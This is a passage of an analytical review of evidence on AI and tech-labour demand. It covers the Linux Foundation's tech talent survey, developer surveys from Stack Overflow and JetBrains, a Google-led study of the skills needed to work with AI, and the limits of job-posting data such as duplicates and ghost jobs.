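
The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) gives the most detail on technical staff. It presents a worldwide survey by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. The survey ran in February 2026 and covered people responsible for hiring, recruiting or training IT staff. Of the 1,077 people who started it, 530 finished, and 400 remained after quality checks. Two thirds were managers hiring or training for their own teams. Only 22 percent worked for organizations headquartered in the United States or Canada, compared with 38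 percent for Europe and 29 percent for Asia-Pacific.

The Foundation advertised the survey on social media and to its subscribers, members and partners, and paid a panel company to find more respondents. The stated margin of error of 4.9 percentage points assumes a random sample, which the survey did not use.

### What a "net hiring effect" of +31 percent means

The survey asked how AI would affect the organization's headcount in 2026. Gerosa and colleagues leave out people who didn't know or said the question didn't apply. Of the rest, 44 percent expected an increase, 43 percent expected no change and 13 percent expected a decrease. They subtract the decreases from the increases and call the result, +31 percent, the "net hiring effect".

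The figure is a balance of answers and doesn't measure how many people employers will hire. The Linux Foundation's own press release wrongly described net hiring as "projected to increase by 31% in 2026".

A net hiring effect can be much larger than the planned change in the number of hires. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asks US employers each year how many new graduates they plan to hire. In its *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026), 33.7 percent of 166 employers planned to hire more graduates than the year before and 11.4 percent planned to hire fewer. The Linux Foundation's method subtracts the second share from the first, which gives a net hiring effect of +22 percent, but the planned increase in hires was 5.6 percent.

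Every respondent also counts equally, whatever the employer's size. Suppose nine firms with 100 technical staff each add five people, while a tenth with 20,000 cuts 2 percent. The net hiring effect is +80 percent, because nine firms grew and one shrank. But the nine added 45 jobs in total and the tenth cut 400, a net loss of 355.

This matters because the largest organizations gave the least positive answers. The table shows the reported effect of AI on headcount in 2025.

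| Employees | Decreased | No change | Increased | Net hiring effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–249 | 3% | 66% | 31% | +28% |
| 250–4,999 | 16% | 38% | 45% | +29% |
| 5,000–19,999 | 10% | 38% | 52% | +42% |
| 20,000 or more | 28% | 48% | 24% | −4% |

The report's summary puts the −4 percent next to the +31 percent, although the first is for 2025 and the second for 2026. The −4 percent also rests on few answers, since probably no more than 60 respondents worked for organizations that large. If 50 of them answered, only two more reported a decrease (14) than an increase (12). The 46-point gap between these organizations and the next size down is much harder to attribute to chance.

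Gerosa and colleagues suggest that smaller firms may be hiring people whom the largest ones have laid off, but the published answers don't show where new staff came from.

### The European answers

The *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (Gerosa and Lawson, 2026) analyzes the 157 European responses to the same survey, so its results are not independent evidence. The margin of error for this subset is higher, at 7.8 points. Europe's net hiring effect for 2026 was +27 percent, compared with +34 percent in the rest of the world.

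The European edition gives a net effect of −15 percent for organizations with at least 20,000 employees, but this is an expectation for 2027. Of those who answered, 54 percent expected a decrease, 8 percent no change and 38 percent an increase. These percentages would match 13 people splitting seven, one and five. With that split, the net effect would have been zero if one of the seven had expected an increase instead.

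Employers seem more pessimistic when they look further ahead. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 12 percent of European respondents expected a decrease in 2026 and 21 percent expected one in 2027. According to the ifo Institute, a German economic research body cited by Gerosa and Lawson, 27.1 percent of German companies expect AI to lead to job cuts over the next five years.

### Which jobs and skills employers say are growing

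Survey respondents also reported how AI had affected the number of people in six kinds of technical job during 2025. Because of rounding, some net figures differ by a point from what subtraction gives.

| Job | Increased | Decreased | Net effect, worldwide | Europe | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific roles | 63% | 3% | +60% | +64% | +58% |
| Software development | 40% | 12% | +28% | +15% | +36% |
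| Technical management | 30% | 8% | +22% | +15% | +26% |
| IT operations | 28% | 12% | +17% | +9% | +21% |
| Quality assurance and testing | 32% | 16% | +16% | +11% | +19% |
| Entry-level technical jobs | 29% | 22% | +8% | −3% | +14% |

Respondents reported decreases most often for entry-level jobs. In Europe, decreases slightly outnumbered increases, and Gerosa and Lawson suggest that AI may be doing tasks that beginners used to start on. But the European figures are lower for every kind of job except AI-specific roles, and the gap is larger for software development (21 points) than for entry-level jobs (17 points). Weaker overall demand for technical staff would explain that pattern at least as well.

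These answers are about the number of jobs, so they give little information about how the work within a job is changing. Gerosa and colleagues also write that developers expect more emphasis on architecture, integration and decisions made with AI, but they cite a white paper by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, for this rather than their own respondents.

The survey's best evidence on skills comes from asking respondents to rate their organization's capabilities for using AI. Fifty-seven percent reported a gap in AI security and risk management, and the same share reported one in AI operations and monitoring, which means keeping AI systems running and watching for faults. Both figures combine "significant" and "minor" gaps. Only 24 percent reported a significant gap in security and 20 percent in operations. Counting gaps of either kind, controlling the cost of AI systems came next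 at 54 percent, and knowledge of the business itself came last at 35 percent.

Thirty percent of European employers reported a significant gap in AI security, compared with 20 percent of employers elsewhere.

Worldwide, 47 percent of respondents said they had too few people in AI engineering, and 40 percent said so for cybersecurity. A year earlier, the figures were 59 and 54 percent, but different people answered each year, which may explain part of the drop. A manager who reports a shortage may also never advertise a job because there is no budget for one. Budget constraints were the second most common obstacle to adopting new technology, named by 47 percent.

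### Training or hiring

When asked how they make sure technical staff have the skills they need, 57 percent of respondents said they train existing technical staff in new areas, 49 percent said they hire experienced people, and 34 percent said they hire inexperienced people and train them. Respondents could choose several answers.

In Europe, training and hiring were almost level, at 63 and 59 percent. European employers were more likely than others to hire experienced people (59 percent, compared with 42 percent elsewhere) and less likely to hire beginners and train them (29 percent, compared with 38).

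The report also states that organizations are 3.5 times more likely to train than to hire. This figure comes from a different question, in which respondents chose one preferred approach for each of 20 technical areas. The ratio leaves out consultants, who also bring in skills from outside. In AI and machine learning, 46 percent of respondents would prioritize training, 19 percent hiring and 25 percent consultants. Hiring and consultants together therefore total 44 percent, almost the same as training. In cybersecurity, where the preference for hiring was strongest, 50 percent chose training and 44 percent chose either hiring or consultants.

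Speed is one of the report's main arguments for training. According to its summary, new hires "take 53% longer to reach productivity", but that figure includes the time it takes to find them. Without that time, hiring looks faster. Half of respondents said a new technical hire reaches normal productivity within three months, and only 28 percent said the same of an existing employee retraining for a new technical role. An employer that can find the right person quickly may save little time by training.

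The report also estimates that 28 percent of new technical staff leave within six months. Respondents chose from wide ranges, the lowest being 0 to 20 percent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The estimate looks high, since US workers have recently been quitting at a rate of no more than about 2 percent a month, or about 11 percent over six months. New hires do leave more often than other staff, and the estimate includes dismissals, but 28 percent of respondents said they lose more than 40 percent of these hires, which is hard to believe of so many employers.

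The Linux Foundation sells courses and certifications, and the survey's sponsor, KodeKloud, sells technical training. KodeKloud also helped distribute the questionnaire, so the survey may have reached customers who already favored training. But British employers gave a similar answer to the Institute of Student Employers, which has a different focus. Its *Entry-level work reshaped not replaced* reports that employers are more likely to develop AI literacy on the job than to recruit for it. The institute polled 144 organizations about entry-level hiring in all fields, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026).

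### What employers value in candidates

Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey valued experience most for technical jobs. The usual way of reporting the answers understates experience's lead because it counts three of the five possible answers as "important".

| What the candidate offers | At least important | Very or extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on experience from earlier jobs | 93% | 73% |
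| Portfolio of past projects | 87% | 52% |
| Certification of skills | 76% | 31% |
| College or university degree | 74% | 29% |

Gerosa and colleagues advise job seekers to get certifications, noting that these ranked above degrees. The difference is only 2 points, though, and slightly more respondents called a degree "extremely important" (10 percent) than a certification (7 percent). In Europe, the two tied at 66 percent. In the experiment with recruiters described earlier, certificates also generally added little to a claim of AI skills. A portfolio has stronger support, and someone who has never had a technical job can build one.

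Employers may lean on work history partly because other evidence has become harder to trust. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 35 percent of respondents had trouble checking the technical skills that candidates claimed. In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers found that two thirds of employers believed graduates and apprentices were using AI to misrepresent their skills, up from around half in 2025. If that is right, AI could hurt beginners by making their applications less believable, even where it can't do their work.

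US employers put general abilities first for entry-level jobs in all fields. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, polled 2,500 people who make hiring decisions. Communication ranked first of eight skills, at 83 percent, and skill with AI tools ranked last, according to *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey* (Lin, 2026). Communication also ranked first in every industry measured. Yet two thirds of employers said AI had changed what they look for in entry-level workers, according to *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026). NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) reports that the poll also found no loss of interest in degrees.

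Graduate recruiters seem to give AI skills more weight. NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* reports that more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills in early 2026, according to a survey with 185 respondents. NACE and Gallup could both be right, because an employer can require a skill and still care more about seven others when choosing between applicants.

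The NACE figure is doubtful for other reasons. In the same survey, only 28 percent of employers said they were looking for graduates who could use AI. Both results can be right only if those employers have an unusually large share of the jobs, or if respondents understood "AI skills" more loosely in one question than in the other. The claim that the figure nearly tripled is also uncertain. For autumn 2025, NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) gives 13.3 percent for jobs and 10.5 percent for entry-level job posts. More than a third is nearly triple the first figure but more than triple the second, so the comparison may mix two kinds of job.

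Either way, a third is far higher than the 5.4 percent of all US postings in which Indeed found AI terms in April 2026. The gap may exist partly because graduate jobs are more often office jobs, where AI is more common, and because employers may expect a skill without listing it. NACE's survey also had few respondents, and only about a fifth of eligible members took part.

In NACE's survey, 11 percent of employers said they were discussing how AI might replace some positions as part of their workforce planning, while more than two thirds were considering using it for tasks within jobs. Just over a quarter said AI had already reduced the need for the tasks that entry-level workers do.

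### How the answers compare with hiring records

Employers' hiring plans can change within months. In autumn 2024, employers told NACE that they planned to hire 7.3 percent more graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class before. By spring, the planned increase had shrunk to 0.6 percent, according to NACE's *Hiring Outlook*. For the class of 2026, the planned increase grew from 1.6 percent in autumn, as Whitford (2025) reported in *Jobs Report*, to 5.6 percent by spring. The spring figures are still plans, not counts of people hired.

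A less obvious problem with the Linux Foundation's "net hiring effect" is that it comes from a question about headcount. A large employer can hire far fewer people for a year and still have almost as many staff, because the missing hires are few compared with its existing workforce. Raymond and Dillon found this pattern at firms that bought GitHub Copilot. A manager at such a firm could truthfully answer that AI had not changed headcount, even though applicants found far fewer openings. The question also covered headcount across the whole organization, so new sales staff would count as much as new developers.

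Respondents also had to judge AI's effect by guessing how many people their organization would have employed without it. A company that grew and adopted AI in the same year may attribute its growth to AI. The firms that bought Copilot, for example, had already been hiring more than other firms. In a European Central Bank analysis of about 5,000 firms, cited by Gerosa and Lawson, firms planning to invest in AI were also more likely to see their employment grow. Only 3 percent of the Linux Foundation's respondents worked for organizations with no plans to use AI, so almost all of its sample came from the kind of employer that tends to be growing anyway.

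Differences in firm size may explain some of the conflict, but the two sources overlap in size. The firms in the Copilot study had about 8,000 employees on average, which is within the range that reported the most growth in the Linux Foundation's survey (5,000 to 19,999).

The surveys and the records match more closely on experience. Employers rate past work most highly when they assess technical candidates, and US employers have been asking for more years of experience in tech postings since 2022. Both sources are also consistent with employers still looking outside for security staff. Cybersecurity had the highest share of survey respondents who preferred hiring to training, and postings in the field have been growing.

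Hiring records only partly match employers' stated preference for filling experienced jobs with their own staff. In the Copilot study, outside hiring of experienced software engineers fell while internal hiring held steady. If a firm that used to fill 100 such jobs a year from outside and 50 from inside cuts its outside hires by 13 percent, to 87, the internal share rises from 33 to 36 percent, even though the firm has moved or promoted no more people than before. A higher internal share is therefore not evidence of a surge in retraining. Hiring records would also miss some training, because a developer who learns to secure AI systems but keeps the same job title isn't recorded as a move.

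## What do developers say about how their work and skills are changing?

Most developers say they use AI at work, mainly to write and debug code, but few trust it with important decisions. They are learning AI skills, and many are still learning ordinary programming. About a quarter think they will probably have to change careers within five years.

The annual survey by Stack Overflow (2026) is the largest recent source that covers most of these questions. It collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and Stack Overflow published the results in October. Many people skipped questions, and only 14,304 (46 percent) answered the one about trust in AI.

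### What developers use AI for

In a developer survey summarized by Ardan Labs, a software training firm, 83 percent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work (*What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*, 2026). Among those who used coding assistants or agents, 73 percent used them daily.

According to the survey's website, 80 percent of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but that figure seems to cover only daily users. If six in ten respondents were daily users, fewer than half of all respondents would have used AI that much.

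The table shows how many developers used AI for particular tasks. The last figure comes from Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) and the others from Ardan Labs. Stack Overflow's own figures for the first two tasks are 2 to 3 points lower.

| Task | Share using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Writing code in familiar areas | 69% |
| Debugging, troubleshooting or restructuring code | 64% |
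| Answering simple technical questions | 59% |
| Writing or improving tests | 58% |
| Getting to know an unfamiliar codebase | 50% |
| Releasing, running or troubleshooting live systems | 20% |

Stack Overflow takes the last figure to mean that developers keep AI away from live systems, where a mistake affects customers immediately. That is probably part of the reason, but many developers never run live systems because a separate operations team does, so the figure would be low even if everyone who did this work used AI for it.

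Developers also do much of their communication without AI. About 75 percent rated AI useful for writing code, compared with 35 percent for communication, and 46 percent neither used it for communication nor planned to. When they need a specific answer about their work, 72 percent turn to colleagues and 60 percent turn to documentation.

### Why the yearly figures don't form one trend

The share of survey respondents using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The survey changed in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, so that year's figure of 83 percent is weak evidence that growth has nearly stopped.

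| | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where people use AI | In their "development process" | In their "role at work" |
| How they answer | Yes or no, with frequency added in 2025 | Tick each kind of tool used, or none |
| Who counts as a professional developer | People who call themselves developers by profession | People who create code as a primary part of their job |

A developer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could have answered no in 2025 and ticked "chat tools" in 2026. A list may also remind people of tools they would otherwise forget. But someone who uses AI only for programming at home might have answered yes to the old question and no to the new one.

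The new definition affects any comparison limited to professional developers. Suppose 80 of 100 professional developers use AI. Ten of the 100 are team leaders who no longer write much code, and five of those ten use AI. The new definition drops the team leaders and adds ten data scientists, nine of whom use AI. The share of professional developers using AI rises from 80 to 84 percent, although nobody has changed how they work.

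The survey may also be reaching a different mix of people, because Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026, 64 percent of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who now take most of their questions to AI may no longer see the invitation, so the survey could understate AI use. It could also overstate AI use if people with strong views on AI are more willing to answer a long questionnaire.

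### How fast agents spread

The clearest sign of change is the rise in daily use of AI agents, from 14 percent of respondents in the 2025 annual survey to 37 percent in a smaller survey in April 2026. The share using agents at all rose from 31 to 59 percent. Daily use was 40 percent among full-stack developers and 52 percent among software architects, who design how the parts of a system fit together.

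This comparison also has a weakness, because the April survey was small and had a different mix of people. The share who used no AI at all rose from 14 to 21 percent, which would be strange if both surveys had reached similar people. But this difference doesn't explain the growth in agent use. Among people who use AI, daily agent use rose even more than it did among all respondents, from about 16 to 47 percent.

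Most respondents kept their agents under supervision. Stack Overflow reports that 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked them from making system changes without approval. About two thirds used only one agent.

### A second survey with higher figures

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also surveys developers every year. Its 2026 report found that 96 percent of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work, according to DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026). This short news item was written by AI, so its figures may be unreliable.

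JetBrains weighted the responses in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) by geography, employment, programming language and use of its own products to make them more representative, much as Revelio weights online profiles. The company acknowledges that some bias may remain. This weighting can't correct for respondents who are unusually interested in AI but otherwise look typical.

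The 13-point gap between the two surveys may be partly because JetBrains' figure covers only employed developers. Their figures for individual tools differ much more. Claude Code's share was 66 percent in Stack Overflow's survey and 39 percent in JetBrains'. Stack Overflow's figure probably covers only people who use coding agents. If so, and if 66 percent of AI users use such agents, Claude Code's share of all respondents would be about 36 percent, close to JetBrains' figure.

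### Trust in the output

Nearly half of Stack Overflow's respondents trust AI when they can easily check its work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
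| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and gets 87 percent, which it calls a huge increase from 31 percent in 2025. Most of that increase probably comes from the change in answer options. Someone who trusts AI "for low-risk work tasks only" counts toward the 87 percent, but might well have chosen "distrust" on a scale from trust to distrust.

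The April survey is better evidence that doubts have eased, although it also compares different groups. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern with agents fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, and the share for security fell from 56 to 44 percent. These were still the two most common concerns.

Surveys find more developers in favor of using AI tools at work than of AI overall. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 62 percent viewed the use of AI tools at work favorably and 22 percent unfavorably. *State of Devs 2026* (Devographics, 2026), an online survey of 5,463 people from July to September, asked for their overall opinion of AI. Its published counts show that 50 percent were positive and 39 percent negative. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a developer can find a coding agent useful and still dislike what AI is doing to the profession or to society.

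### What developers are learning

When Stack Overflow asked which skills people were learning, 79 percent named AI skills and 52 percent named new coding skills, and respondents could choose both. The first figure doesn't show whether the training works or whether employers reward it. Some people may be learning AI skills because their managers told them to.

AI has also become a common way to learn, though hardly anyone relies on it alone. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a survey of almost 900 people in February, only 1 percent used AI with no other source, while 58 percent combined it with technical documentation. Early- and mid-career developers tended to go to AI first, while experienced developers tended to start with the documentation. Lack of trust in the results was the main obstacle to learning with AI, affecting 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent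 of daily users.

That difference could mean that people trust AI more as they get used to it, or that people who distrust it use it less. The difference matters for beginners, who have the least knowledge to help them notice a wrong explanation.

### How developers see their job prospects

A sizable minority of developers are worried about their careers. Devographics asked people how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26 percent thought it likely, 50 percent unlikely and 24 percent about even. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover layoffs, illness and companies moving work abroad.

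Some of that worry comes from experience. A quarter of respondents had been laid off at some point, and nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months. Nearly half had experienced job insecurity during their careers. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer a survey about working life, so these shares may be too high for developers in general.

In Stack Overflow's survey, 33 percent said they were unhappy at work, 22 percent said they were happy, and the rest chose "complacent". Stack Overflow reports that fewer people were happy than the year before. But unhappiness at work is a poor measure of job prospects, because how developers feel about a job may not reflect how secure it is.

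Stack Overflow also reports an increase in people working alone, from 3.9 to 10.5 percent, and suggests that AI agents are helping developers set up on their own. Its survey website describes this as growth in freelancing and self-employment, but according to its blog, the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. The increase was in the share who described their organization as having one person. That share would rise without any change in work if contractors who gave a client's size in 2025 chose "just me" in 2026.

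### Four groups of skills

In *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied what it takes to use AI well, with a small group of experienced developers who already relied on it. Surveys with fixed answers can count the people who use a tool, but they provide little information about the skills needed to use it well.

The researchers used DACUM ("Developing a Curriculum"), a method in which expert workers break their own job into tasks and list what each task requires. A recruitment agency narrowed a pool of more than 3,000 developers to seven, and an eighth came from Google's network of outside experts. All eight had used AI coding tools daily for at least six months and said that AI had a "major" or "transformative" effect on their work.

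The eight met for two and a half days from May 31 to June 2, 2024. Thirteen Google employees helped prepare the material beforehand and check it afterward. The researchers merged duplicates and excluded the testing of AI models, which is specialist work. This left 12 goals and 75 tasks. They sorted the skills needed for these tasks into four groups.

As an example, suppose a developer asks an agent to let an online shop's customers download their past orders.

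| Group | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Using generative AI | Choosing a tool, giving it what it needs and recognizing its typical failures | Noticing that the agent has called a library function that doesn't exist |
| Core software engineering | Coding, testing, debugging, system design and judging risk | Seeing that the code loads every order at once and would crash for large customers |
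| Adjacent engineering | Related technical fields, such as cybersecurity | Checking that customers can't open each other's orders by changing a number in the web address |
| Adjacent non-engineering | Users, customers, the business, competitors and the market | Knowing that most customers want the file for their accountant, so it must include tax |

Only the first group of skills is specific to AI. A developer who is good at prompting but little else would probably miss the other three problems, because the program might appear to work in a quick test.

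Of the 75 tasks, 58 involved planning and 42 involved coding, and some involved both. This differs from the usual picture of AI as a tool for typing code faster. These figures count tasks, not hours, so they don't show that the developers spent more time planning than coding.

Kam and colleagues conclude that ordinary developers will need the skills of today's senior developers. Employers' demand for more experience fits that conclusion, but the study didn't test it. The study had no junior developers to compare with the experts, and it excluded experienced developers who had tried AI and found it unhelpful. Six of the eleven researchers worked at Google, which sells AI coding tools. The workshop also took place before coding agents such as Claude Code existed, although the researchers expect their description of the work to apply to agents too.

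### Specifying, reviewing and rejecting

The study describes working with AI as six steps, which developers may skip, repeat or take in a different order. In the online shop, they could go like this:

1. Identify: the developer finds what the agent needs to know, such as where the shop stores its orders.
2. Engage: the developer describes the task, the limits and the result, including who may see which orders.
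3. Evaluate: the developer reads the code and tries it with a very large account.
4. Calibrate: the developer tells the agent that it crashed and asks for the orders in smaller batches.
5. Tweak: the developer corrects the remaining details by hand.
6. Finalize: the developer records what changed and why.

Writing a prompt is only part of the second step. Employers advertising for AI skills may ask for "prompt engineering" or a product such as Copilot, but those terms leave out most of this work. The evaluation step in particular depends on knowledge that isn't labelled as an AI skill. Early-career engineers in a study described earlier similarly named checking a model's output as a separate skill.

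Rejecting bad code can decide whether AI saves any time, though Kam and colleagues don't list it as a separate step. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Specifying it for an agent and reviewing the result takes 20 minutes, and the code is good 70 percent of the time. When the code is bad, one developer throws it away and writes the program by hand, for a total of 80 minutes. Another spends two hours trying to repair it, for a total of 140 minutes. On average, the first developer needs 38 minutes per task and the second 56, so the first saves 22 minutes and the second only 4. A third developer who doesn't notice the bad code will seem fastest, at 20 minutes per task, until the code fails.

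### Opinion and records of work

Most of the evidence that reviewing has become a bigger part of the job is opinion. According to DoNews, 58 percent of developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey said they had to do extra review of AI-generated code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* that JetBrains also found teams under pressure from the number of changes waiting for review. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers and describes a "verification bottleneck", in which the time AI saves goes into correcting and rewriting unreliable code. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits if companies believe this.

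A survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, also found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The tools probably didn't become so much less useful that year, since they were improving quickly. Different people may have answered, or developers may now compare their speed with last year's, when they already had AI, instead of with their speed without it.

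Records of work support part of this account. Kam and colleagues cite field experiments in which developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, with no detectable loss of quality. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews. If a team completed 50 a week and each took half an hour to review, a 26 percent increase would raise weekly review time from 25 hours to 31.5. More output can therefore create a review bottleneck even when quality doesn't drop, unless the changes are smaller or reviewers also get faster.

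The records are less clear on whether using AI well requires experience. Kam and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which developers with less than a year's experience sometimes took 7 to 10 percent longer with AI than without it. In the experiments mentioned earlier, novices often gained the most speed. These findings could both be true if AI helps beginners with small, well-defined tasks but slows them down when they have to judge a complicated answer.

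Hiring records offer only indirect evidence that firms increasingly need people who can judge code. After firms had a chance to buy Copilot, the experienced engineers they hired had worked for more years than those hired before, but the records don't show what work the new hires did. Firms' own code records would be a more direct test because they can show who reviewed each change, how many changes the reviewer sent back and which ones the team later undid.

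## How far can job advertisements be trusted as evidence?

Job advertisements are fairly reliable evidence of whether employers want more or fewer developers, because researchers can check the number of postings against official vacancy counts. They are weaker evidence of which skills employers want, because there is no official count of skills to check them against.

Errors matter most when they change over time. If a database misses a fifth of each year's postings that name a skill, every figure is too low but the trend is still right. If it misses a fifth one year and a tenth the next, demand for the skill will seem to rise by 12.5 percent even if nothing has changed.

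### Jobs that employers never advertise

Employers fill many jobs without a public advertisement. A manager may hire a former colleague, promote someone from another team or offer jobs to last summer's interns. Research by Steven Davis and colleagues, cited in Workshift, a news site about education and work, found that more than 40 percent of US hires in a given month happen at workplaces that had reported no vacancies at the end of the month before. Some of those employers probably advertised and filled a job within the month, so this is not the share of hires made without an advertisement.

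Researchers who rely on job advertisements probably underestimate demand for beginners, since firms often recruit students through universities and internships. If firms filled more junior jobs through personal contacts, the underestimate would grow, and postings would show a fall in junior demand that was partly a change in recruiting. But payroll records, which don't depend on advertising, also show weak employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, so unadvertised jobs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

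Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that the number of postings on Indeed generally rose and fell with official vacancies in the United States and five European countries, including during the pandemic. The mix of occupations in the postings matched that of newly hired people less closely. The correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.72 to 0.86 in five countries but only 0.53 in Spain, where postings were concentrated in a few fields, including software development.

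Indeed tested its own data, but an OECD working paper found a similar weakness in Lightcast's. *How well do online job postings match national sources* covers Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and reports a considerably better match by region than by occupation or industry. Comparing developer postings in Texas and Ohio is therefore probably safer than comparing postings for developers with those for accountants.

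In the United States, computing jobs are overrepresented in online postings. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes an analysis of 11.5 million National Labor Exchange postings that expired in 2025. Computer and mathematical jobs made up 7 percent of the postings but only 4 percent of workers' job changes. Construction was underrepresented, with 2 percent of postings and 6 percent of job changes, because many builders find work through subcontractors or union halls.

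Job advertisements overrepresent computing jobs, which inflates the share of all postings that mention AI. Suppose 40 percent of computing postings and 3 percent of others mention AI. The overall share is 4.5 percent if computing jobs make up 4 percent of postings, but 5.6 percent if they make up 7 percent. Researchers can correct for this by weighting postings to match the official mix of jobs, or avoid it by comparing postings within one occupation.

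### One job counted several times

Duplicate postings can make one database look larger than another when it isn't. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite a 2019 University of Virginia comparison of the National Labor Exchange with Burning Glass, as Lightcast was then called. For the same region and period, Burning Glass had 124 postings for every 100 in the Exchange, but 29 percent of them were duplicates, compared with 6 percent in the Exchange. Removing duplicates left Burning Glass with 88 postings for every 94 in the Exchange. Lightcast may have improved its methods since then.

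A recruitment agency's copy of an employer's advertisement could pass Lightcast's duplicate checks and be counted as a second job because it carries the agency's name. A single remote job can also appear in dozens of states, which LMI on the Web gives as a main reason for the excess of computing postings.

Remote jobs can distort skill figures for a single state. Suppose a state has 100 local developer postings, 10 of which ask for AI skills. Employers elsewhere list another 50 remote jobs there, and 20 of those ask for AI skills. The share of the state's postings that ask for AI skills doubles from 10 to 20 percent, and the same 50 jobs also enter the figures for every other state where they are listed. Researchers can avoid this by counting each remote job once in national figures and leaving remote jobs out of state figures.

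Reposting gives extra weight to hard-to-find skills. Under Lightcast's 60-day limit, a security job that an employer keeps advertising on new sites for six months can count three times, while a helpdesk job filled in two weeks counts once.

### Advertisements with no job behind them

Some employers advertise jobs that they don't intend to fill soon. These "ghost jobs" let a company collect résumés for later or look as if it is growing, and they can cost little to post. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reports that a job site charged a manufacturer $400 a month for three listings when it needed only one hire, so the other two were effectively free.

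The most common estimate is that about a fifth of postings are ghost jobs. According to Fortune (2025), the figure is 18 to 22 percent for jobs listed through Greenhouse, a recruiting software company. But Greenhouse counts any listing with no hiring activity as a ghost job, as Boyle (2024) explains in *‘Ghost jobs’ are rising in this bellwether for the white-collar economy*. That includes real jobs caught in a hiring freeze and old listings that nobody took down. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Axios (2026) that some companies also keep "evergreen" advertisements up because they always need more people for the same job.

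Ng reached a similar figure, up to 21 percent, from 269,347 Glassdoor reviews of job interviews. ChatGPT labeled some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, and a smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest. The agreement with Greenhouse is not very reassuring, because an employer with no job to fill may never interview anyone, and a slow or confusing interview can happen for a real job. Ng also had no confirmed ghost jobs to test the method on.

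Higher estimates of the share of ghost jobs often mistakenly compare the openings on one day with the hires over a whole month. Allwork.Space's *Millions Of “Ghost Jobs” Haunt The U.S. Labor Market* (2025), for example, puts the share at nearly a third because the US had 7.4 million openings in June 2025 but only 5.2 million hires. If employers posted 5.2 million jobs a month and took 43 days to fill each one, 7.4 million would be open on any given day even if every one led to a hire.

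SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports Revelio's finding that hires per posting have halved since 2019. That could reflect more ghost jobs, but a rise in duplicate postings or in remote jobs posted in many places would also lower the ratio.

Ghost jobs, which are postings with no real job behind them, probably make demand for specialized skills look higher than it is, because Ng found more of them in specialized industries and at larger firms. Suppose 20 of 100 developer postings are ghost jobs. If 6 of those 20 ask for machine learning, compared with 10 of the 80 real ones, the measured share of jobs asking for it is 16 percent, but the true share is 12.5 percent.

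Boyle reports that ghost jobs had become less common in technology by mid-2024. If so, some of the fall in tech postings came from a drop in advertisements that never led to jobs.

Removing postings that stay up for a long time isn't a good solution because it would also remove real demand for scarce skills. As Ng points out, the employer may be struggling to find the right person. Linking postings to later hires at the same firm is a better check, though someone hired from another candidate pool or moved internally may not match the advertisement.

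### Missing years, padded lists and unstated skills

In the studies that the University of Virginia team reviewed, Burning Glass had a figure for experience in only 52 percent of postings. Leaving out the rest can change the result. In Westby and colleagues' October figures for developers, the junior share of all postings fell by 5.7 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 if none of the postings without a figure were junior, but by only 1.3 points if all of them were. They tried to reduce this uncertainty by predicting the missing years of experience, but reporting both extremes would make the problem easier to see.

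Most of the text in a job advertisement has little to do with skills. Workshift cites an analysis in which the average advertisement had roughly 1,000 words, and a typical one had fewer than 200 that were arguably related to skills. Much of the rest comes from company templates and legal requirements, so a change to one template can affect the overall figures. If a company with 3,000 of a state's 50,000 developer postings adds a sentence about AI to all of them, the share mentioning AI can rise by 6 percentage points.

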